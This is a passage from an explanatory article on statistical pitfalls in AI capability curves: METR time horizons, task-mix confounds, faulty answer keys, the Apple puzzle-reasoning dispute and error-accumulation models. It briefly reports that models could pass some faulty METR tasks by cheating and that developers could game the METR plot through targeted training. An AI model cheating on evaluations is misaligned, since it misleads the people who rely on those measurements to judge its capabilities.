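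The most reliable remedy is to time more people. In the worked example, four independent timings per task would cut V to 0.25, and the strong model's 50% point would be overstated by 13% instead of 65%. If the budget is small, it is best spent on tasks near the end of the suite, where the errors don't balance.

### Errors that all go the same way

If every recorded time is too long by the same factor, every 50% point is too long by that factor too, but the slope and the rate of growth from one model to the next don't change. METR's times probably contain an error of this kind. METR says its times likely overestimate how long an expert takes, because the people it hires know much less about each task's background than someone doing the same work in their job. METR (2026) also estimates that different conventions for timing people could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

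In a reanalysis published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, so it leaves out people who might have finished if they had kept going. Accounting for failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

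An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more serious because it stretches or squeezes the axis. If METR's more skilled contractors attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would have misleadingly short times compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler identifies this as the only bias that can't be tested with the available data, and says it could change the doubling time.

### When the hard bins hold a different kind of task

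A curve can fall even when the property used to measure complexity has no effect on the model's performance. For example, if a model passes 90% of programming tasks and 30% of research tasks, whatever their length, its pass rate will fall with length when the longer bins contain a larger share of research tasks.

| Human time | Share of programming tasks | Accuracy on programming | Accuracy on research | Pooled accuracy |
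|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 90% | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 30% | 90% | 30% | 48% |
| 4 to 16 hours | 10% | 90% | 30% | 36% |

The model does exactly as well on a 10-hour programming task as on a 10-minute one, but the pooled curve crosses 50% somewhere between one and four hours, so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model loses track of long tasks. If the next model passes 60% of research tasks and is otherwise the same, pooled accuracy in the longest bin rises to 63%. The 50% point then moves beyond the end of the suite, although the new model handles length no better.

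A changing mix of task types can also hide a real decline in accuracy. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on programming tasks and from 50% to 20% on research tasks between the shortest bin and the longest. If programming tasks make up 10% of the shortest bin and 90% of the longest, pooled accuracy rises from 54% to 56%.

METR's results show signs of this problem. For example, Opus 4.6's time horizon is long partly because the model is particularly good at the RE-Bench optimisation problems. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise its model's score by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity prompts. It also speculates that Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly on 2-to-4-hour tasks because Anthropic avoids training its models on cybersecurity.

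METR concluded that the tasks it added in January 2026 probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. It called this a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria, and said the update had shown that it is important to define which tasks a suite should represent.

Comparisons across workplaces suggest that time horizons can depend heavily on the kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% time horizons based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research work. The METR-based values are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-based values from the models' scores on a separate index of AI capabilities rather than measuring them directly, so some of the gap may come from that conversion.

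The evaluator can fix this by drawing a separate curve for each type of task. For the data in the table, this gives two flat lines. If the evaluator needs a single curve, each type should have the same weight in every bin. With equal weights, pooled accuracy in the example is 60% in every bin.

Neither method works if a task type is missing from part of the length range. If every task over 8 hours is a research task, no analysis can separate the effect of length from the effect of task type, so the evaluator has to write some long programming tasks.

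Dividing a suite by task type also leaves few tasks for each curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers a partial solution for benchmarks that publish only overall scores. Its method uses estimated task lengths to find the 50% point that makes a model's predicted average score equal its actual score. On METR's own tasks, the results were within a factor of 2 of the full method's and usually within 25%. The estimate can be badly wrong when a model's 50% point is far from the benchmark's median task length.

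### Telling noise from real differences in difficulty

Scatter among tasks of the same recorded length can come from errors in the times or from real differences in difficulty. Both flatten the curve, but only the timing errors need correcting. The curve should include the real differences because it is meant to show, for example, how often a model succeeds on one-hour tasks, including the easier and harder ones.

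Moss disputed METR's estimates of the 80% point, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Moss fitted an item response model in which tasks of equal length could differ in difficulty, and calculated the 80% point in two ways. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the length at which the model passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time was 21 minutes. The length at which it passes 80% of randomly chosen tasks was only 0.8 minutes, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. METR's figure was about 15 minutes, and Moss concluded that METR had overstated 80% points by roughly a factor of ten.

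METR staff replied that their curve already describes randomly chosen tasks, because the fit uses every task near a given length, hard or easy. Moss accepted that it was wrong to say METR's method described tasks of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR then suggested why the 0.8-minute figure was so low. Moss had estimated the spread in difficulty from all the tasks, including those with guessed lengths, so errors in the guesses counted as real differences in difficulty. The statistician's own model separated tasks with guessed lengths from the rest and gave 80% points about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

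An evaluator can separate the two sources of scatter by timing the same tasks again. Disagreement between the timings gives V directly, and any scatter in model results beyond what V explains shows how much the complexity measure leaves out.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* proposes a plot to check whether human time still predicts task difficulty well enough. It shows each task's difficulty for models, estimated from their results, against the logarithm of human time. The reference line rises 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log time, the slope at which human time explains half of the variation in difficulty. Across METR's suite as a whole, it explains more than half. If a section of the plot is flat but widely scattered, the tasks there are hard to predict or the evaluator needs a different measure. The plot would also reveal a change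 in the relationship when a suite grows to include longer tasks, which a straight-line fit would miss.

### Wrong answer keys among the hard items

An error in the answer key causes correct answers to be counted as failures. Such errors are likely to be more common among hard items, because people are also more likely to make mistakes when writing and checking them. A puzzle with no solution has the same effect if a model that correctly says so is marked wrong.

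Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly at every level of complexity, and its answers never match a wrong answer key. If the keys are wrong for 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the questions in four bins of increasing complexity, these errors alone lower its recorded accuracy to 89%, 87%, 81% and 63%.

The problem gets worse as models improve. The next table assumes 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong keys.

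| Accuracy on the 970 sound questions | Failures on sound questions | Failures caused by wrong keys | Share caused by wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 194 | 30 | 13% |
| 95% | 49 | 30 | 38% |
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 76% |

If 3% of answer keys are wrong, the curve of a weak model hardly changes, but the wrong keys account for most of a very strong model's apparent mistakes. If the rate is just as high among the easiest items, no model can reach 99% accuracy even on the shortest tasks, so points on the curve that depend on that level of accuracy can't be measured.

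Even a carefully built task suite can need many repairs. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, about a third of the suite in total. Usually the task description was confusing, the scoring function had errors, or models could easily pass by cheating. The share with faulty scoring is therefore smaller than a third, and METR doesn't say whether the faulty tasks were mostly long ones.

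Such faults are harder to rule out in long tasks. A successful human attempt shows that a task is possible and that the scorer accepts a correct solution. METR guesses a task's length when nobody has attempted or completed it, so broken tasks tend to have guessed lengths. Most of the suite's longest tasks also have guessed lengths, so they lack the evidence that a successful attempt would provide.

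Scoring can also overstate performance. METR searches its runs for signs of cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. In other work, METR found that measured performance drops substantially when people, rather than an automatic check, judge a model's output as a whole.

An evaluator can correct a curve by having experts check a random sample of items from every bin. If a share e of the answer keys in a bin is wrong and the model rarely matches a wrong key, the model's true accuracy is about its recorded accuracy divided by 1 − e. In the hardest bin of the example, 63% divided by 0.7 gives the original 90%. The sample has to include items the model passed, because checking only failures can raise the score but never lower it, and would miss every item that an overly generous scorer wrongly passed.

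### Items chosen because models failed them

Benchmark designers sometimes keep only the items that current models fail, so that the test stays hard for longer. This makes the models used for filtering look worse than they are, because some of their failures were due to chance.

Suppose a model always passes 30 of 90 tasks, always fails 30 and has mixed results on the other 30, the same proportions as GPT-5 on METR's tasks of about two hours. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, its true accuracy is 50%. A designer runs the model once on each task and builds a new benchmark from the 45 it fails, which are the 30 it always fails and 15 of the mixed ones. The model's score on these tasks is 0% in the first run, but if the designer runs it again, it passes about half of the 15 mixed tasks and scores 17%. A different model that is equally good overall, but whose failures are unrelated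 to the first model's, would score 50% and look like a major advance.

METR's comparison of two Claude models on its public tasks shows how much the choice of tasks can change the measured gain. To find out which tasks accounted for Opus 4.6's high score, METR listed the six public tasks on which Opus 4.5 had not always succeeded. That selection is sensible for tracing the cause of a change, but it would be misleading as a measure of progress. Average success on the six tasks rose from 17% for Opus 4.5 to 78% for Opus 4.6, a gain of 61 points. Opus 4.5 always succeeded on the other 28 public tasks, so its average over all 34 was 85%. Even if Opus 4.6 also succeeded every time on those 28, its average would be 96%, a gain of 11 points.

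The effect on the curve depends on which complexity levels the designer filters. If the designer filters only the hard levels, accuracy drops suddenly where those levels begin, and the drop looks like a limit of the model. If the designer filters every level, the easy levels keep only items that are hard for reasons the complexity measure misses. The filtering model's curve then starts as a flat line at zero, and other models' curves are likely to be flatter than on unfiltered items.

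Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. In the table above, 3% of the full set of 1,000 questions have wrong keys. If a designer keeps only the questions that the 95% model failed, the share is 38%. Experts therefore need to check a filtered set more thoroughly than an ordinary one.

The best remedy is to choose items by a rule that doesn't use model results, such as taking a random sample from each range of human time. If a filter is necessary to keep the test hard, the designer should leave the filtering models off the curve, along with close relatives that share their weaknesses. Running the filter several times and keeping only the items a model fails every time removes many of those it failed by chance. In the example, requiring two failures would cut the first model's score on a fresh run from 17% to 10%. The remaining items would still be skewed toward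 that model's weaknesses, so the designer should also keep a random sample of unfiltered items to show what the filter has changed.

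## Why accuracy falls as tasks lengthen, and the dispute over sudden failure

Instances of a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi differ only in size, so a changing mix of task types can't explain a falling curve. Accuracy still falls as the puzzles grow, often steeply. Some researchers attribute this to small errors that add up over a long answer. Others think the models' reasoning itself stops working beyond a certain complexity.

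### A constant chance of error at each step

The simplest model of the fall assumes that a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that one error spoils the answer. Accuracy on a task of n steps is then

a = pⁿ

This curve falls gradually when plotted against n. With p = 0.999, accuracy halves every 693 steps. Plotting accuracy against the number of disks, N, makes the drop look sudden, because the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

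| Disks | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 4,095 |
| Accuracy at p = 0.999 | 97% | 88% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the accuracy. Squaring barely changes an accuracy close to 100%, but repeated squaring soon reduces 60% to almost nothing. An evaluator who saw only the top and bottom rows might conclude that the model hits a limit at about 10 disks, even though it is equally reliable on every move.

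The width of the drop doesn't depend on p. For pⁿ to fall from 90% to 10%, n has to grow by a factor of about 22, which takes about 4.5 more disks. Cutting the error rate to a tenth moves the curve about 3.3 disks to the right without making it steeper. A drop much narrower than 4.5 disks is therefore evidence against a constant error rate.

### The Apple puzzle study

The dispute began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size.

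| Puzzle | Goal | What N counts | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | Disks | 2ᴺ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers by slides and jumps | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river | Actor–agent pairs | 11 moves for N = 3, then roughly linear |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Blocks | Roughly linear in N |

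Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for the main models. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They describe three regimes. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to near zero, the result that made the paper famous.

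Two constant error rates would produce much of this pattern. Suppose reasoning cuts a model's error rate per move from 1% to 0.2%. On the Tower of Hanoi, the versions without and with reasoning would score 93% and 99% with 3 disks, 28% and 78% with 7, and 0% and 2% with 11. The gap is large at 7 disks and small at 3 and 11, even though neither version works any differently as the puzzle grows. But constant error rates can't explain why the non-reasoning models sometimes did better on small puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to "overthinking", in which the reasoning models often found a correct solution early on easy puzzles and then explored wrong ones.

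The constant-error model also doesn't cover reasoning effort. In the study, the language models used more reasoning tokens as puzzles grew, then fewer as accuracy approached zero, even though they were well below their token limits. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted it as a limit on how far reasoning can scale.

They then put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles. Accuracy did not improve, and it broke down at about the same puzzle size. They call this a limitation in following logical steps. The same result would also be expected if the model already knew the method and made mistakes carrying it out. The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret because the pseudocode in that prompt tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have to search for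 the solution.

### Objections and replies

The clearest mistake was in River Crossing, where N pairs of actors and agents must cross in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The original experiments kept k at 3 for the larger puzzles, so every instance with six or more pairs was impossible. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that models were getting zero on these impossible instances.

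In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues limit River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They add that the mistake did not cause the breakdown, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication, shows that the number of pairs is a poor complexity axis for this puzzle. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable instances, with ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves are safe. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that had defeated the earlier models.

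The argument about output length is less clear-cut. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a list for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000, which is over the limit. An earlier version of the comment had models reaching the limit with far fewer disks because it assumed they had to repeat the list of moves as they worked. Lawsen revised it after readers pointed out that they don't. Most models failed before 9 disks, and the list for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so Lawsen accepts that a hard limit can't explain the breakdown.

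In a revised argument, Lawsen says that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the errors come too early for this to explain them. The first wrong move typically came at about move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for 8 disks, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for 10. A model that stopped to save space would leave an unfinished list of correct moves, so Shojaee and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this point. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

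Early first errors fit a constant error rate. If a model gets 1% of its moves wrong, its first error comes at about move 100 on average, however long the full solution is. A constant rate fits less well with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, where the first error came after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. If these are averages over 25 attempts, chance alone would not often produce so large a difference. The error rate may rise when there are more disks to keep track of.

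Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the breakdown by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always pick its most probable next token. The model failed with 8 disks, whereas with normal sampling it solved 18.2% of attempts at 8 disks and broke down at 9. They conclude that sampling doesn't cause the breakdown. But the experiment can't show whether the underlying decline is sudden. There is only one standard puzzle for each number of disks, and at temperature zero a model should give the same answer to it every time. Accuracy at each number of disks can then only be 0% or 100%, so the curve has to drop suddenly.

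The result with sampling is compatible with a constant error rate per move. If accuracy is 18.2% at 8 disks, such a rate predicts about 3% at 9 disks. A model with a true accuracy of 3% would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time.

Lawsen's other main test asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, wrote a short function that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They did so with very high accuracy and used under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues answer that standard solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so writing one reveals little about a model's ability to carry out the steps. Both points can be true, since the functions and move lists together suggest that models know the method but don't execute it reliably.

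Lawsen also objects that counting moves treats easy and hard moves alike. Shojaee and colleagues largely agree in their revised paper. When they plotted accuracy against the number of moves, it fell consistently within each puzzle, but the relationship differed between puzzles. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi attempts that needed about 100 moves but failed other puzzles that needed about 10. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this may be because River Crossing examples are rarer in training data, but they did not test this. They now use complexity mainly to track a model's performance within one puzzle.

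### What later models and methods achieve

By 2026, newer models could solve larger puzzles in a single response, but which model did best depended on the puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each with five or six levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6 and got furthest on Checker Jumping. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level. No model solved level 5 of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs.

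Models don't always reduce their reasoning effort as problems get harder, either. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan in Blocks World. In its reasoning, the model listed the blocks in the way of each target block and dealt with them in order. But the model could solve these problems, and the earlier models cut their effort only near the point of breakdown.

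The largest gains came from dividing the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model handled a single move. The system made several calls for each move, counted each response as a vote, and accepted an answer once it led every other answer by a set number of votes. It also discarded responses that showed signs of being unreliable.

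The arithmetic shows why voting helps so much. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and there is only one competing wrong answer. With a required lead of k votes, the chance of accepting the wrong move is

1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

With a lead of three votes, the chance of an error on each move is about one in a million, so a run of 1,048,575 moves has a 34% chance of being perfect. With a lead of four, the chance of a perfect run is 99%.

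Voting works only if the errors are independent, and in some puzzles they are not. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer, more votes make that answer more likely to win. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for two of the Apple puzzles and measured the error rate at each step. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. On Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few had error rates above 50%.

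This produces curves that don't fall steadily. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved Checker Jumping when it worked one move at a time with voting, along with the results for Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD. When the votes disagree, LEAD has the model predict eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, then takes a vote among those predictions.

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
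|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| One move at a time, with voting | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The model solved a 288-move puzzle almost every time and never solved a 255-move one. One or two steps that the model consistently gets wrong can explain this, but the length of the solution can't. The hard steps also differed greatly between models, so they are not a fixed property of the puzzle. The Apple paper reports that its models broke down on this puzzle at four checkers of each colour, or 24 moves, although they did not have the best strategy in the prompt.

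### Errors that build up over an answer

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that accuracy falls because small errors accumulate in a model's attention mechanism, the part that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. They reject both a constant error rate and a collapse of reasoning as explanations. Their theory rests on four assumptions and covers repetitive tasks with one correct answer, such as arithmetic, in which each step depends on only a few earlier tokens.

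1. A small hypothetical network can reproduce a model's answers to a given prompt. It has the same design as a network that does the task perfectly, but its parameters are slightly off.
2. These slight differences push the network's output away from the correct output. The next token is wrong exactly when the length of this error is greater than a threshold, τ.
3. The largest error in an answer has q independent components. Each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
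4. The variance grows with the length of the task, c, so that v = σ²c^(2α). If the errors from different tokens are unrelated, α is ½. If they all push the same way, α is 1, the value Raju and Netrapalli choose.

An answer is correct if even its largest error stays below the threshold. Accuracy is therefore the probability that the squares of the q components add up to less than τ². Divided by v, that sum follows a standard distribution called chi-squared. Writing r for qσ²/τ² and setting α to 1 gives

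a = P( χ² with q degrees of freedom < q / (r c²) )

Raju and Netrapalli write the same quantity with gamma functions:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

The product rc² is the average squared error divided by the squared threshold. It reaches 1 at c = 1/√r, so r sets the length at which accuracy drops. The parameter q sets how sharply accuracy drops, because a sum of many random components varies less around its average than a sum of a few.

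For q = 2 the formula reduces to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares this curve with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error | 100% | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Constant error rate | 89% | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% | 2.5% | 0.07% |

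When errors accumulate, accuracy stays near 100% at first, then falls faster, then tails off slowly. For q = 2, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% as the length grows by a factor of 4.7, compared with 22 for a constant error rate. The factor is 3.3 for q = 3 and only 1.6 for q = 14. On the Tower of Hanoi, where each added disk doubles the length, a factor of 3.3 is less than two disks. Gradually accumulating errors can therefore look very much like a threshold.

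The paper's main text wrongly states that accuracy falls as c^(−2αq) for long tasks. Expanding the formula gives c^(−αq), as the paper's appendix does. The case q = 2 and α = 1 confirms this. When rc² is large, 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)) is close to 1/(rc²), so doubling the length divides accuracy by 4, while the exponent in the main text would divide it by 16. In the table, accuracy drops by a factor of about 4 each time, from 6% to 1.6% to 0.4%.

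### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each length. The tasks included reversing a list, adding decimal and binary numbers, multiplying by 7,869, and repeatedly multiplying a number and adding another. The formula fitted most of the results well. They say a constant error rate per output token does not fit.

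Their version of the Tower of Hanoi bears directly on the Apple study. The puzzle always had 10 disks, and the models had to write out only the first c moves. The disk labels were shuffled so that a memorised solution would not work. The prompt also gave a rule for finding each move from its number in binary, so the models did not have to plan the solution. Accuracy still fell towards zero as c grew, and the formula fitted the fall, with q between 3.0 and 3.4 for all three models. By these fits, accuracy is about 60% at 34 moves for DeepSeek-R1, at 62 moves for Flash and at 115 moves for Pro.

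Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the errors come from accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues had found that models still break down when given an algorithm, and took this as evidence of a deeper limitation. The two groups largely agree that models fail at execution, but disagree about whether unreliable execution is a failure of reasoning. Accuracy curves can't settle that disagreement.

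The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy changed erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths, which would violate the first assumption. When they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and set out a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the model's results followed the curve. This supports their explanation, but it also means that the formula applies only when a model keeps to one method, and an evaluator can't always tell whether it does.

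The theory also led to an improvement. If errors arise because a model attends to the wrong digits, then labelling each digit with its position should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit carried its own power of x. Flash then did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. In the fitted curves, the length at which the average squared error reaches the squared threshold rose from about 7 digits to 16.

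The meaning of q is more doubtful. Raju and Netrapalli interpret it as the number of directions in which a model can plausibly go wrong, which should be small if only a few wrong tokens compete with the right one. In binary addition, every digit of the answer has only one wrong alternative, yet the fitted values are 5.2 to 9.5. A task that requires a list of 1s and 2s gives values up to 13.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro's value for addition with the fixed procedure is 0.56. The intermediate working may add other ways to go wrong, which could explain the high values but not one below 1.

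This matters because they chose α = 1 to make q easier to interpret, and the data alone don't favour it. Averaged over all tasks and models, the misfit was 0.49 for both α = ½ and α = 1, and the best-fitting α was 0.74. The experiments also didn't observe any errors in the attention mechanism. They tested the shape of the curve, and anything that builds up with length and causes a failure at some threshold could produce a similar curve.

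### Claims of thresholds and of exponential decay

Utsho and colleagues read the same kind of curve as a sign of brittle reasoning. They argue that accuracy should decline gradually if models really follow algorithms, and abruptly if they rely on pattern matching. They place the "collapse threshold" where accuracy falls most steeply:

λ* = the complexity λ at which |d Acc(λ)/dλ| is largest

Every curve that falls has a steepest point, so this definition gives a threshold whether or not one exists. For the Tower of Hanoi, the constant-error curve with p = 0.999 has its threshold at about 10 disks. Utsho and colleagues approximate accuracy on most of their sequential puzzles as pᴸ, where L is the length of the solution, which they note leads to a sharp drop. By this formula, a model that follows the right algorithm with a small constant error rate would appear to collapse.

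Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about formal logic in *Logical Phase Transitions*. They score each problem by adding its number of reasoning steps to a count of its logical operators, weighted by kind. Accuracy stayed fairly stable over some ranges of this score and dropped abruptly in others, a pattern they compare to ice melting and water boiling.

The comparison depends on how the axis is scaled. The score's transformation was chosen partly to fit the data better, and stretching or squeezing an axis can create or remove a cliff, as counting disks instead of moves does. Some of the paper's other results look gradual. Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning step by step, scored 75.5%, 58.4% and 39.4% on problems of low, medium and high complexity. These figures don't show a cliff, though three broad bands could hide a sharp drop over a narrow range of complexity.

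Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose that an ideal reasoning model's accuracy should decay exponentially:

a = exp(−λκ)

Here κ is the smallest number of basic steps that solves the problem, and λ is the rate at which the model's accuracy decays as κ grows. This is the constant-error model with λ = −ln p. Since κ is usually impossible to calculate, they test two consequences of the formula. Accuracy should never rise with complexity, and accuracy on two unrelated questions asked together should equal the product of the separate accuracies. A model that scores 80% on one question and 70% on another should get both right 56% of the time.

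They wrote 40 questions for the first test and made 30 versions of each, repeating the same operation from 1 to 30 times. For the second test, they joined 250 pairs of mathematics problems from different subjects. Most models passed the first test reasonably well but not the second. Passing the first is weak support for exponential decay, because any steadily falling curve would pass, including Raju and Netrapalli's. The failures on the second test count against exponential decay as a description of current models, though the proposal concerns ideal models.

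### Observations that would separate the accounts

Doubling the length of a task tests whether the error rate is constant. If it is, accuracy at length 2c is the square of accuracy at length c. In the example with r = 0.0001, accumulated error gives 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200, well below the 40% that squaring predicts. The flat stretch at the start of the curve is stronger evidence against a constant error rate. Averaging over instances with different constant error rates can produce a long tail but not a flat start, because such an average always falls fastest at the beginning. The test works only if the horizontal axis shows the number of steps.

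The position of the first error is more informative than the final score. If the error rate is constant, the same share of the remaining error-free attempts should fail at each step. If errors accumulate, mistakes should be rare early and more common later. If a few steps are unusually hard, errors should cluster at the same steps in every attempt, as Pushkin and Abbé found in Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues recorded the first wrong move in each failed attempt, so their data could support such a test.

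Splitting a 200-step task into four blocks of 50, each in a new prompt that begins from the correct state, should help only if errors build up.

| Account | One response | Four fresh blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 40% | 40% |
| Accumulated error (q = 2, r = 0.0001) | 22% | 93% |

The evidence that accuracy falls because errors accumulate is mixed. Pushkin and Abbé found that working one move at a time was generally more reliable than writing the whole solution in one response, which favours this explanation. But individual moves still went wrong in isolation, when almost no errors could have accumulated. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the current position, and it still failed at around 8 disks. Their prompts didn't supply a rule for each move, so some of these failures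 may have come from the model's planning of how to continue from the middle of a solution.

At a real threshold, accuracy would drop from high to almost zero over a narrow range of lengths, and that range should stay narrow when the evaluator tests the lengths in between. The standard Tower of Hanoi is badly suited to finding a threshold because its solution length jumps from 127 moves to 255 and then to 511. Raju and Netrapalli's version, which asks for the first c moves of a fixed puzzle, can fill those gaps. Even a narrow drop would not rule out accumulated error, since a large q also produces one. An evaluator would also need to check whether the drop moves when the model starts afresh every 50 steps. If accumulated error is the cause, the drop should move to much longer tasks.

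## Rescaling results so that different datasets fall on one curve

The standard Tower of Hanoi varies only in its number of disks, so all of a model's results fit on one axis. Real datasets often differ in several ways. For example, Xie, Wang and Jia (2021), in *Independent Asymmetric Embedding for Information Diffusion Prediction on Social Networks*, tested CDK, a model that predicts who will share a message on a social network. It scored 0.182 on data from Twitter and 0.085 on data from Digg, a site where users vote for stories. The score may be lower on Digg because sharing there is less regular, but the Digg network also has about twice as many users, which makes the right ones harder to pick out even if sharing is equally regular.

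Rescaling is meant to remove the effect of settings such as network size, so that the curve shows only how accuracy depends on the irregularity of the data. Xie and colleagues, who proposed the engine analogy, tried this on several thousand datasets.

### The prediction task and its score

When a user posts a message and others pass it on, the users who share it form a sequence ordered by time. A model trained on past sequences receives only the first user of a new one and has to predict which other users the message will reach. Xie and colleagues chose a version of the task that relies on the order of users in past sequences and ignores the content of the messages, because they wanted the irregularity of the sequences to be the main source of difficulty.

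The content diffusion kernel (CDK) places every user at a point in an abstract space. During training, it moves users who share a message early closer to the user who started it. To make a prediction, it ranks the other users by their distance from the message's source.

The score is mean average precision (MAP). For one sequence, the average precision is

AP = (1/L) × Σ h(k)/k

L is the number of users the message reached. The sum covers those users, k is each user's rank in the prediction, and h(k) is the number of correct users among the top k. MAP is the average of AP over all test sequences.

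Suppose a message reaches users A, B and C, and the model's ranking is A, D, B, E, C. The correct users are at ranks 1, 3 and 5, and the fractions of correct users up to those ranks are 1, 2/3 and 3/5. AP is the average of these fractions, or 0.76. Swapping A and C in the ranking leaves AP unchanged, because it depends on which ranks hold correct users and not on the order in which the message reached them.

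### Average pairwise comparison entropy

Xie and colleagues measure a dataset's complexity by how inconsistent the order of its users is. Their measure, average pairwise comparison entropy (APCE), takes three steps to compute.

1. For each pair of users who appear together in at least one sequence, find p, the share of those sequences in which a given member of the pair comes first.
2. Turn p into an entropy, PCE = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0 if the order never changes, 0.47 if one user comes first 90% of the time, and 1 if each comes first equally often.
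3. Average the PCE values, weighting each pair by the number of sequences in which both users appear.

The paper's example has two sequences, 1,2,3,4 and 1,3,2.

| Pair | Sequences with both users | Order | PCE | Weight × PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
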